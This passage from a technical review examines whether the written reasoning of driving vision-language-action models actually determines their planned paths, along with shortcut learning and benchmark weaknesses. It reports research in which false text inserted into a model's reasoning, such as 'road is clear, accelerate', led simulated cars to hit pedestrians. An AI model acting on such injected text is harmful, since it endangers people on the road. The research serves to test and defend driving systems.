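| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.28 |

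Removing the written reasoning of AutoVLA and ORION changed their paths more than altering its meaning did. On average, replacing the text with filler or deleting it moved their paths about 16% as much as blanking the cameras did, while the three edits to its meaning moved them about 3% as much. Only one of those three edits had a strong effect on Alpamayo-R1. All three affected Alpamayo-1.5, moving its path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

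Suppose a model writes that it will stop for a pedestrian on a crossing, and the negation edit changes this to say that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed. At 40 km/h, a car that followed the new sentence would travel 71 metres in the 6.4 seconds that an Alpamayo path lasts, while a car that braked firmly would stop after 12 metres. If the text controlled the path, the edit would move the endpoint by about 59 metres. Across all the scenes, negation moved AutoVLA's path by an average of only 2 to 4 centimetres more than a paraphrase did. It moved the endpoint of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about 2 metres. Many of the edits describe a smaller change than stopping versus driving on, and an average can include a few large shifts. Even so, these results suggest that the text does not usually decide the manoeuvre.

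An auditor who has approved the sentence has therefore not checked what caused the path. The network may still have responded to the pedestrian, who remains in the image, and a car that brakes despite a false "path clear" is doing the right thing. The original text may also have had some influence, because if the image and the sentence both favour stopping, the image alone may be enough to keep the path unchanged after the edit. Blanking the camera images gives only a rough scale for comparison, since it removes everything in view at once and produces input unlike anything a driving model normally receives.

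### Removing the object the model named

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene instead of the text. They edited every camera frame to erase the object that the model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and then had the model write its reasoning and plan again. This produced 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

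The new text never mentioned the object that was missing from the images, so the text does depend on what the images show. However, the new path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

They did count how often a model's unedited path ended on the side its text named. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as chance would predict. The Alpamayo figures may be low partly because of how matches were counted. A nudge shifts the car by less than a lane, so on a bending road the side where the path ends depends mostly on the bend. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) compared 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's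 texts with their paths by hand, and they warn that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. They judged 100 of the texts accurate, safe and coherent, and 74 of those matched the path.

### Agreement is not dependence

AutoVLA's text and path describe the same manoeuvre about nine times in ten, yet changing the meaning of the text barely changes the path. Comparing the text and path is enough to check that they agree, but establishing that the path depends on the text takes an intervention, such as changing the text and seeing whether the path changes.

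*VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), found the two properties in different models. ORION's text and speed agreed in 74% to 100% of cases in the CARLA simulator, depending on the scenario and distance. The researchers then took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout another drive, where it shortened the planned path at 82% of steps. The path was reacting to the text but not to its meaning, since shuffling the words at random left the effect almost unchanged, and replacing the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated, nearly doubled it.

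Alpamayo-1.5's driving matched its text less often, partly because it had already slowed to a crawl while the text still called for braking. But the meaning of the text did affect its driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the model travelled 20 metres less than usual in the first 5.9 seconds. They then placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted "road is clear, accelerate". The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four, although it always stopped when they did not change its text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

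Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper bound. Alpamayo was trained on real video, so it probably interpreted the simulated images less well and relied more on the text. This may explain why Manalu and colleagues found a smaller effect with real images, and why *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports no measurable influence of the text in the same model. If so, the model depends most on its text when the images are hard to interpret, which is also when the text is more likely to be wrong.

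### Is the reasoning a by-product?

A year before the Manalu study, Song, Huai and colleagues proposed the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). According to this hypothesis, a model's written reasoning is a by-product of training, and its plan comes mainly from the text it receives about the car's speed, recent positions and route. They trained versions of one vision-language model on about 50,000 real driving samples, leaving out different inputs and outputs, and scored the resulting three-second plans out of 100.

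| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning made no real difference, and neither did removing both the reasoning and the cameras. Manalu and colleagues object that such comparisons involve separately trained models, so they can't show whether one model's path depends on its own text. That objection applies to the table, but Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in a trained model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the model's open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

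The benchmark is a bigger limitation. A car's current motion largely determines where it will be over the next three seconds, so a model can pass the test without cameras, and reasoning has little chance to help. The hypothesis fits the models that Song and colleagues trained, and it nearly fits AutoVLA and ORION. Alpamayo-1.5 is an exception, because the meaning of its text has some effect on its path even when it receives real images.

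### Can training connect the text to the path?

To address the decoupling problem, NVIDIA follows imitation learning with reinforcement learning that rewards the quality of the text, the quality of the path and the consistency between them. To score consistency, software converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compares them with the decision in the text. The consistency reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this training improved reasoning quality by 45%, as graded by another AI model, and consistency by 37%.

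The consistency reward measures agreement between the text and the path, which can rise because the text has begun to guide the path or because the model has become better at describing a path it would have produced anyway. The editing experiments are better evidence for NVIDIA's approach. Alpamayo-1.5, which had reinforcement learning, responds more consistently to the text's meaning than the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which did not. Manalu and colleagues say that the two models differ only in this last stage of training. But NVIDIA's data sheet for the newer model, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), lists a newer underlying language model, and Nguyen and colleagues add that Alpamayo-1.5 trained on more data. It is therefore plausible that reinforcement learning caused the difference, but this has not been established.

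NVIDIA also has evidence that reasoning improves driving. Counting the best of six attempts on difficult scenes, a small model trained with chain-of-causation text had an average path error of 0.87 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for one trained on paths alone. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning that improves driving functional, and distinguish it from faithful reasoning. They compared Alpamayo's outputs in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the path often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

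Foutter and colleagues then trained a model with a critic that checks five links between the scene, the steps of the reasoning and the path. On German roads, 61% of its outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths, but its path error was about 4% higher. They also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model's text and path both responded properly in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes. They stress that faithful reasoning must pass every check, but that passing does not prove it is faithful, because the model may still produce the path without using the text.

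To rule that out, a developer would have to close the other routes:

$$\text{scene} \rightarrow \text{text} \rightarrow \text{path}$$

This would be a concept bottleneck made of words. The planner would lose details such as the exact distance to the pedestrian, and nothing would correct a false sentence before the car acted on it. Nguyen and colleagues infer a similar trade-off from their simulated collisions: when the path depends more on the text, the text explains the driving better, but a mistake in the text can do more harm.

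### What can the text contribute to an assurance case?

NVIDIA suggests using the text to diagnose whether a failure lay in perception, reasoning or action generation. This is not straightforward because the three don't happen strictly in sequence, and the action generator has its own access to the images. Suppose the car brakes late for the pedestrian behind the van, and its text was "keep lane, the road is clear". Engineers could sensibly suspect perception first, but the action generator may have failed for another reason. They can test their hypothesis by correcting the sentence or erasing the person from the images, then generating the path again.

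The text a driving model writes can help with debugging even if it doesn't reflect how the model chose its path. If the model mentions a vehicle that isn't there, the scene is worth examining whether or not the error affected the path. Yu, Feng and Elbaum judged 50 of 150 Alpamayo-1.5 texts unreliable, and 43 of those made claims that the images did not support. The text was reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. Because the scenes were chosen for variety, these are not rates for ordinary driving, but they suggest which manoeuvres to test more.

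A mismatch between text and path can also serve as a warning while the car drives. Among the 100 reliable texts, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. This use doesn't require the text to be faithful either, only that mismatches tend to accompany danger. Most mismatches were harmless, so a monitor based on them would raise many false alarms. It would also miss any case where the text and the path contain the same mistake.

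Showing that a car slowed because of a pedestrian, or that it will slow for the next one, requires interventions on the network that drives the car. The model's written reasoning cannot support either claim. NVIDIA shrinks its Alpamayo models for use in vehicles, so a developer who showed that the large model's path depends on its text would have to show it again for the small one.

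## Why do driving networks learn misleading cues?

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks trained on the same recordings of a human driver. Network A's input shows the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B's input is the same, except that the dashboard is masked. Both networks fit the recordings closely, but only B drives well. A has learned to brake when the light is on, whether or not there is a pedestrian. On the road, the light stays off until A brakes, so A never starts braking.

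The light is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but fails when conditions change. Relying on it is a case of causal confusion, because A treats the light as a cause of braking when it is an effect. A drove worse than B even though it had more information.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the games, they printed the action as a small symbol on the screen. Networks without this extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol was better at predicting the expert's moves in unseen recordings but worse at playing the game.

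They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted the expert's driving in unseen recordings better than one that did not. Developers normally use this test to check that a network has learned something general. But the network that did better on it drove worse, covering only about half the distance (145 against 269), needing more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and colliding nearly twice as often (6.49 against 3.38, with a wide spread around both figures).

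### Inertia and copying

Few developers would show a network the brake light, but most give it the car's speed, because it needs the speed to tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach a target speed. The speed can mislead the network in the same way as the brake light. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting "inertia problem", in which a stopped car stays stopped. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the system records ten frames a second. About 300 frames pair zero speed with no throttle, and only one or a few pair it with pulling away. A network can therefore be right in more than 99% of these frames by applying no throttle whenever the speed is zero, whatever colour the light is.

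Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2 to 100 hours of expert driving in CARLA. They counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as the training data grew. Most of the best results came from 10 hours of data, because the extra hours mostly repeated common behaviour.

The copycat problem is a more general version, in which the network repeats its previous action. A few past camera frames show whether the car was braking, so the network doesn't need that action as a separate input. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car. The expert brakes at once, but a network that copies its previous action brakes late or not at all.

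A short sequence of actions shows why training favours copying. Let 1 mean "brake" and 0 mean "don't brake", and let the pedestrian appear at step 5. The copying rule repeats the previous action.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying rule on the recording | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying rule on the road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

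The rule, which repeats the previous action, is wrong only at step 5 of the recording, because the previous action there is always the expert's. When the rule drives the car, the previous action is the one it chose itself, so the car never brakes. The rule scores even higher on a longer recording. With ten decisions a second and one change of action every ten seconds, it is right 99% of the time. A network that responds to the pedestrian but makes random errors in 3% of frames would score lower and drive far more safely.

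Real networks usually mix copying with other cues, so they are more likely to brake late than to fail to brake at all. If copying delays braking by half a second at 40 km/h, the car needs nearly 18 metres to stop instead of 12.

### Planning without cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested how well a network could plan a car's path without any view of the road. Their AD-MLP is a small network whose 21 inputs are the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They used nuScenes, a public data set of about 1,000 driving scenes that was then the usual open-loop test. AD-MLP's path was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a camera-based research planner, and 1.03 metres for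 UniAD. VAD had a lower collision rate (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference was only two or three of 4,819 samples.

The command contained part of the answer, because it was "turn left" if the human driver's car moved more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy and argue that its score shows a weakness in the test.

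Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions and got a similar result in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They also compared each planner with and without information about the car's own motion, and added a measure of how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road.

| Planner | Average path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
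|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Motion and command only | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD with motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| UniAD without motion | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| VAD with motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD without motion | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |

The car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes dataset, so continuing at the current speed gives a lower path error than UniAD without motion data. The new measure, which tracks road-edge crossings, separates the planners better, because the network that uses only motion data crosses the road edge nearly twice as often as UniAD with motion data.

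These scores show that the test allows a shortcut, but not that the camera-based planners use it. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues changed VAD's inputs. Blank camera images made its perception fail completely but barely affected its plan, whereas a false speed reading changed the plan greatly. Two years later, Song and colleagues found the same pattern in vision-language models, which scored as well without cameras or reasoning as with them.

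### Newer benchmarks

In response, *NAVSIM* (2024) removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, which cut that strategy's score from 79% to 22%. It also took the route command from the road map instead of the human driver's path. Instead of scoring the distance to that path, it used a four-second simulation to score collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

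Another benchmark, Bench2Drive, tests networks in closed loop on 220 short routes in CARLA. It scores driving much as CARLA does, and hitting a pedestrian halves the score. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that AD-MLP scored 18.05 and completed no route without an infraction, while the paper's own model scored 86.97 and succeeded on 71.97% of routes. Open-loop tests can also expose the shortcut if the scenes are varied enough. In *DriveE2E* (2025), AD-MLP had the largest path error and the worst closed-loop driving.

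By 2026, the simplest shortcut no longer worked on these benchmarks, but a more elaborate one did. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera input of DrivoR, the planner that scores several candidate paths, with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. This version receives information about the road layout and where traffic tends to be dense, but not about the vehicles, pedestrians or signals currently present.

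| Input to DrivoR | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own motion and command only | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| Plus memory of earlier drives | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Plus current cameras, no memory | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |

On NAVSIM, a planner without cameras, which can't see the current traffic, scores within three points of one that can. Löwens and colleagues attribute this to each test starting in the middle of a manoeuvre. If the human driver had begun to brake for a red light, the car's initial speed and acceleration reveal this, and the memory shows where the crossing is. The planner only has to keep braking for four seconds. Bench2Drive removes this clue by starting each route from a standstill. The camera-free planner also did badly in another simulator, RealEngine, when the test inserted extra road users, scoring 28.1 compared with 53.8 for the version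 with cameras.

Other results suggest that a planner can score well on NAVSIM while reacting little to traffic. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), two planners that received the true state of the scene scored about 88, only four points above the best camera-based network in the comparison. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls the first version of NAVSIM largely saturated and notes that it doesn't test whether a network relies on background shortcuts. An assessor therefore can't use a high NAVSIM score to show that a car responds to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

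Bench2Drive is better suited to this but can penalize inertia too little. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that most recent publications use a protocol that leaves slow driving out of the main score. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark's separate comfort score mostly measures how long the car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models.

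*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out that vision-language models could get better driving scores through causal reasoning or through new shortcuts in the language, and that standard driving metrics can't distinguish the two.

### Causal confusion or feedback?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reject the causal explanation of de Haan and colleagues' experiments. The network in those experiments could observe everything that influenced the expert's action, so ordinary imitation would learn the right behaviour given unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert. Spencer and colleagues attribute the problem to feedback, in which the network's small mistakes become part of its next input and then compound. In their example, a car that brakes wrongly at a yellow light keeps braking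 because its last action was to brake.

Spencer and colleagues' argument requires data that cover every situation, so it is consistent with Codevilla and colleagues' finding that inertia grew with more data. The extra hours contained mostly more of the same driving, and a hundred hours with few examples of pulling away don't cover every situation.

Spencer and colleagues concede that the causal diagnosis is right when the expert responds to something the network can't observe. For example, a driver might brake on hearing a siren, but the network has no microphone. In the recordings, the driver's previous brake command is evidence of the siren, so copying it may be the best prediction available. On the road, the previous command is the network's own and contains no such evidence. Training on more recordings would only reinforce the copying, because they would contain the same pattern.

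The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the problem is feedback, developers should train the network on the situations its own driving creates. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) observes that such methods change where training measures the error, but the network still learns to predict the expert's action from what the network can observe. Such training does not help with the siren, because that prediction is itself misleading. If the problem is causal, developers have to find out which inputs the expert responds to, then remove the others or record the missing ones.

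Spencer and colleagues divide the feedback problem into three levels of difficulty. If the network can represent the expert exactly, more data is enough. If it can't, but the expert occasionally visits every situation the network will reach, developers can run the network in a simulator to see where it goes and adjust the training on existing recordings to match. If the network reaches situations the expert never visited, the recordings don't show how to recover, and developers have to ask the expert.

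### How well do the remedies work?

ChauffeurNet hid the car's past motion in half of its training examples, which forced the network to use other cues. De Haan and colleagues report that their own method did significantly better than this in their tests. Removing the motion history entirely roughly halved collisions in the Grand Theft Auto experiment, but it also removes useful information, such as where a pedestrian was before a van hid them from view. The network may also start using another input as the same kind of shortcut. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drones, withholding the last velocity command caused the network to rely on the measured velocity instead.

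Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to predict speed from the image, so that its visual features would capture the traffic lights and free space that affect speed. In an unseen town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Inertia still occurred, and they say the method is not a final solution.

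Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a car that uses more throttle gets stuck less but hits other cars more, so they measured both inertia (getting stuck) and collisions. Their method selected two of 128 learned variables as causes of speed, and they report that it cut inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods. The method tests whether a variable's past values help to predict future speed. This identifies true causes only if the data include everything that influences speed. If the data are incomplete, the method could mistake a dashboard brake light for a cause.

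Chuang and colleagues split the network in two. One part sees past frames and learns to predict the difference between the current action and the previous one, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. The other part chooses the action from the current image and the first part's features. In the eight-step sequence, the differences are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, so the first part can't get the right answers by repeating the previous action and has to detect what changed at step 5. Chuang and colleagues report better driving in CARLA than with earlier methods, but they withheld the car's speed from every network in the comparison. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen in a network that receives the car's speed, as most do.

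In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) blame the demonstrations. Human paths vary with driving style and small control errors, and a network may link this noise to irrelevant features of the scene. They instead train the planner mainly on the lane centrelines that the network's own perception module detects, and penalise paths that overlap with where other road users are likely to be. The network scored 78.08 on Bench2Drive and completed 48.64% of routes successfully, well ahead of the same design trained by imitation alone. Later models have passed this score, partly because they learned from a better expert. The result shows better driving but doesn't directly measure whether the network relies less on misleading cues. Centrelines also don't show when to brake, so braking for a pedestrian depends on the penalty and on perception detecting the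 person in time.

**Asking the expert.** De Haan and colleagues train one network to drive with any subset of its inputs hidden. They find the situations where versions with different inputs hidden disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. In the dashboard example, one version uses only the pedestrian and another only the light. With a pedestrian ahead and the light off, the first brakes and the second drives on, so a single answer from the expert identifies the better version. De Haan and colleagues report needing orders of magnitude fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations that the network reaches. However, $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets, more than a billion for 30 inputs, and Samsami and colleagues consider the method too demanding for driving. It also requires a camera image already separated into meaningful factors.

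Reinforcement learning in simulation is a remedy that needs no expert. A network that hits a pedestrian because it copied its past motion loses reward, even if copying matched the recordings well. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a test for copying from Waymo's public driving data. They gave a planner the same second of history with different destinations, such as straight on or left, so that continuing the past motion could not be right every time. They report that adding reinforcement learning made their planner safer and more adaptable than imitation alone. The planner received positions and a map instead of camera images, so the test doesn't cover visual shortcuts. The method also depends on the simulator including events where copying leads to lower reward.

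### Can copying be the best solution to the training task?

Most of these remedies treat copying as a side effect of limited or unrepresentative data. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is the exact optimum in one type of design, so no amount of data removes it. They study robots that keep a large trained model frozen and add a small network to correct it. When a human operator takes over, the small network learns the difference between the operator's action $a_h$ and the frozen model's action $a_b$.

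In a car, the frozen model might choose 40 km/h where the human drives at 25, so the correction to learn is −15. Suppose the small network receives $a_b$ as an input along with the scene $x$. Any correction $\Delta$ it produces can be written as $f(a_b, x) - a_b$, where $f$ is the action that the car finally takes. The training error is then

$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = f(a_b, x) - a_h$$

The frozen model's action $a_b$ cancels out, so for any data set, learning the correction is the same task as learning the human's whole behaviour from scratch. The small network copies $a_b$ with its sign reversed and discards what the large model had learned. Guo and colleagues solve this by withholding $a_b$ from the small network.

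The algebra is correct, but it doesn't fully support the argument. Cancelling the frozen model does no harm if $f$ is good, and more data would improve $f$. Cancelling is harmful because a small network trained on a few takeovers can't learn to drive from scratch. The proof also assumes that the small network can represent any function of its inputs. Under that assumption, withholding $a_b$ would not help if the frozen model computes it from the same images, because the small network could compute it too. Withholding $a_b$ must therefore work because the small network is limited. In one real test, the corrected robot inserted a plug successfully 53.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the uncorrected robot, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding $a_b$.

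Guo and colleagues distinguish their case from inertia and the copycat problem, where the speed or previous action happens to predict the right answer. Their theorem would apply to a car in which a small network corrects a frozen planner and receives the planner's path as input, but it doesn't apply to a driving network that outputs a complete path.

The same algebra also gives a reason to doubt Chuang and colleagues' remedy. Their network learns $a_t - a_{t-1}$ from past frames, which can reveal $a_{t-1}$. At steps 5 and 6 of the sequence, the pedestrian is in view and the right action is to brake, but the difference is 1 at step 5 and 0 at step 6. The network could tell these steps apart by working out whether the car was already braking, which is the information the method is meant to remove. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective can't guarantee its removal, though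 they found that the objective resolved most of the copying in their tests. A developer using the method can check the trained network by changing the motion history while keeping the current image fixed, and measuring how much the braking changes.

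## Can anyone guarantee that the network responds to causes?

Changing one factor, such as a car's motion history, shows whether braking depends on that factor in one scene. A safety argument needs grounds for the much broader claim that the network brakes because of pedestrians, red lights and stopped cars, not because of things that usually accompany them.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe as seeing, doing and imagining. A traffic light illustrates the difference:

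- Association (seeing): how often do cars stop when the light is red? Recordings of traffic are enough to estimate this probability, $P(\text{stop} \mid \text{red})$.
- Intervention (doing): would a car stop if someone switched the light to red? This is $P(\text{stop} \mid do(\text{red}))$, where $do$ means that someone sets the light, whatever it would otherwise have shown.
- Counterfactual (imagining): a car drove through on green. Would it have stopped if the light had been red? The answer has to take account of what happened on that particular drive, such as how closely the car was following another.

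A driver who ignores traffic lights and only copies the car ahead would still stop at most red lights, because the car ahead usually stops. The driver's stopping is therefore strongly associated with red lights, but if someone switched the light to red with no car ahead, the driver would go straight through.

A causal guarantee for a driving network would say that the plan changes when a relevant factor changes and stays put when an irrelevant one does. Let $s$ be a scene, $s_R$ the same scene with a relevant factor changed, and $s_I$ the same scene with an irrelevant factor changed. For every scene in the ODD, the planned path $\pi(s)$ would have to satisfy

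$$d\big(\pi(s_R),\,\pi(s)\big) \ge \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad d\big(\pi(s_I),\,\pi(s)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the distance between two paths, $\delta$ is the smallest change that counts as a response and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. A car that swerves into oncoming traffic when a pedestrian appears would also satisfy the condition on relevant factors. A useful guarantee therefore has to specify the right change as well, which brings back the semantic gap. It also has to specify what is relevant in each scene, since a pedestrian on a footbridge doesn't matter to the car below but the same person at the kerb does.

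### What recordings leave open

Suppose that in every recording, the car ahead stops exactly when the light is red. A driver who responds to the light would then produce the same data as one who responds only to the car ahead.

| Situation | In the recordings? | Driver who obeys the light | Driver who copies the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, car ahead stops | Yes | Stops | Stops |
| Green light, car ahead drives on | Yes | Drives on | Drives on |
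| Red light, car ahead drives on | No | Stops | Drives on |

A network trained on these recordings has no evidence about which driver to imitate. GTRS, the planner whose "car ahead" feature influenced its traffic-light score, may have learned some of each driver's behavior.

More varied recordings would settle this case, but the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that they don't settle every case. The theorem concerns structural causal models, which list the variables in a system and give a rule for how each one gets its value from the others and from random outside influences. For almost every such model, another model would produce exactly the same recordings but give a different answer to some question about interventions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) specifies that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model picked at random would have zero probability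 of being one.

Collecting more of the same data or using a larger network does not remove the limit. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of models in which even infinite recordings leave out an amount of information that grows with the square of the number of variables. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that no neural network, however expressive, can predict the effects of interventions from observational data alone.

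Under the theorem, recordings can still settle particular questions when combined with outside knowledge. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that researchers usually overcome the barrier by assuming something about the causal structure, sometimes based on expert knowledge. In driving, for instance, everyone can agree that pressing a brake pedal does not turn a traffic light red.

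The limit also applies to what recordings reveal about human drivers and roads, not to what engineers can learn about a finished network. Because the network is software, they can change one input and rerun it as often as they like. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that imitation learning will pick up the right causes, but engineers can still test afterwards whether a particular network did. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because the network's own actions are interventions, although in a simulator their effects are only as realistic as the simulator.

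### When imitation is still valid

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out when a learner can match an expert who observed something the learner cannot. Its main example uses drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights, which the drivers could see.

The table reduces the problem to yes-or-no variables. A and B stand for two traffic situations, and all four rows are equally likely. The rule for the right action is artificial, chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

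| Speeds and positions | Tail light of car ahead | Right action, which the expert takes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Off | Accelerate |
| A | On | Don't accelerate |
| B | Off | Don't accelerate |
| B | On | Accelerate |

The learner receives only the first column. In both situations the expert accelerated half the time, so a learner that copies the expert's behaviour perfectly also accelerates half the time, but at random. It earns an average reward of 0.5, while the expert earns 1. No other rule based on the first column does better, so neither more footage nor a larger network would help.

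Zhang and colleagues proved that ordinary imitation works if the learner receives everything that directly influenced the expert's action, which fits Spencer and colleagues' argument. They also proved that when some influences are hidden, the learner can still match the expert's results on average if some set of its inputs accounts for every connection between the expert's action and the outcome, apart from the action's own effect. The learner then copies how the expert acted given those inputs. If no such set exists, no method can guarantee those results for all recordings that fit the causal diagram, though the probabilities in particular recordings sometimes make imitation possible.

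The tail light fails this condition because it influenced the driver and also determined whether accelerating was safe. Suppose instead that a song on the radio makes some drivers accelerate. The learner can't hear the song, but this does no harm if the song affects safety only by changing how people drive. The learner's speeds will vary as much as the drivers' did, with the same results on average. Those results include the drivers' mistakes, so even a valid imitation may drive unsafely.

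Choosing the right inputs can mean leaving some out. In a second highway example, the recordings also show whether a car in the left lane is braking. The weather affects both that car's braking and the outcome, but the expert never responded to the left-hand car. A learner that received only the speed of the car in front reproduced the expert's results almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018 between the two distributions of outcomes. When it also received the left-hand car's braking, the distance rose to 0.2937, because the learner's speed came to depend on that braking, and so on the weather, in a way that the expert's did not.

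Developers can use this theory to decide what to record. A car with a forward camera can see tail lights, so the drone problem doesn't arise. Other information is harder to record, such as sirens, or the car horns and screeching tyres that *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) mentions. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives an example in which a learner can't imitate an expert because it has no access to the speed limit.

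The larger difficulty is that someone has to supply the causal diagram, and recordings alone can't show that it is right. A diagram with five named variables is manageable, but a driving network receives millions of pixels. In July 2026, *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* extended the theory to longer and more complex tasks, such as guiding a simulated ant-like robot across a maze in a hidden wind. Its methods reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the causal structure almost always failed. The researchers knew the diagram because they had built the tasks, none of which involved driving.

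### Can driving models tell causes from bystanders?

*CausalDriveBench*, which Chembu, Rao and colleagues published in September 2026, provides causal diagrams for 850 real street scenes from nuScenes. The diagrams sort visible objects by their effect on the car that recorded the scene:

- An object is active if removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A green light at the junction is active because the car is proceeding on it.
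- A dormant object has no effect yet, but could have one within half a second through a single realistic action of its own. A pedestrian at the kerb who is moving towards the road is dormant.
- A distractor is visible but is neither active nor dormant, such as a car parked on the far shoulder.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the diagrams. Human reviewers checked all of them and corrected 46%, most often because the model had treated a distractor as a cause. The researchers then generated 7,285 questions about causes, interventions and counterfactuals. An independent check of 365 questions found three wrong answers in the answer key.

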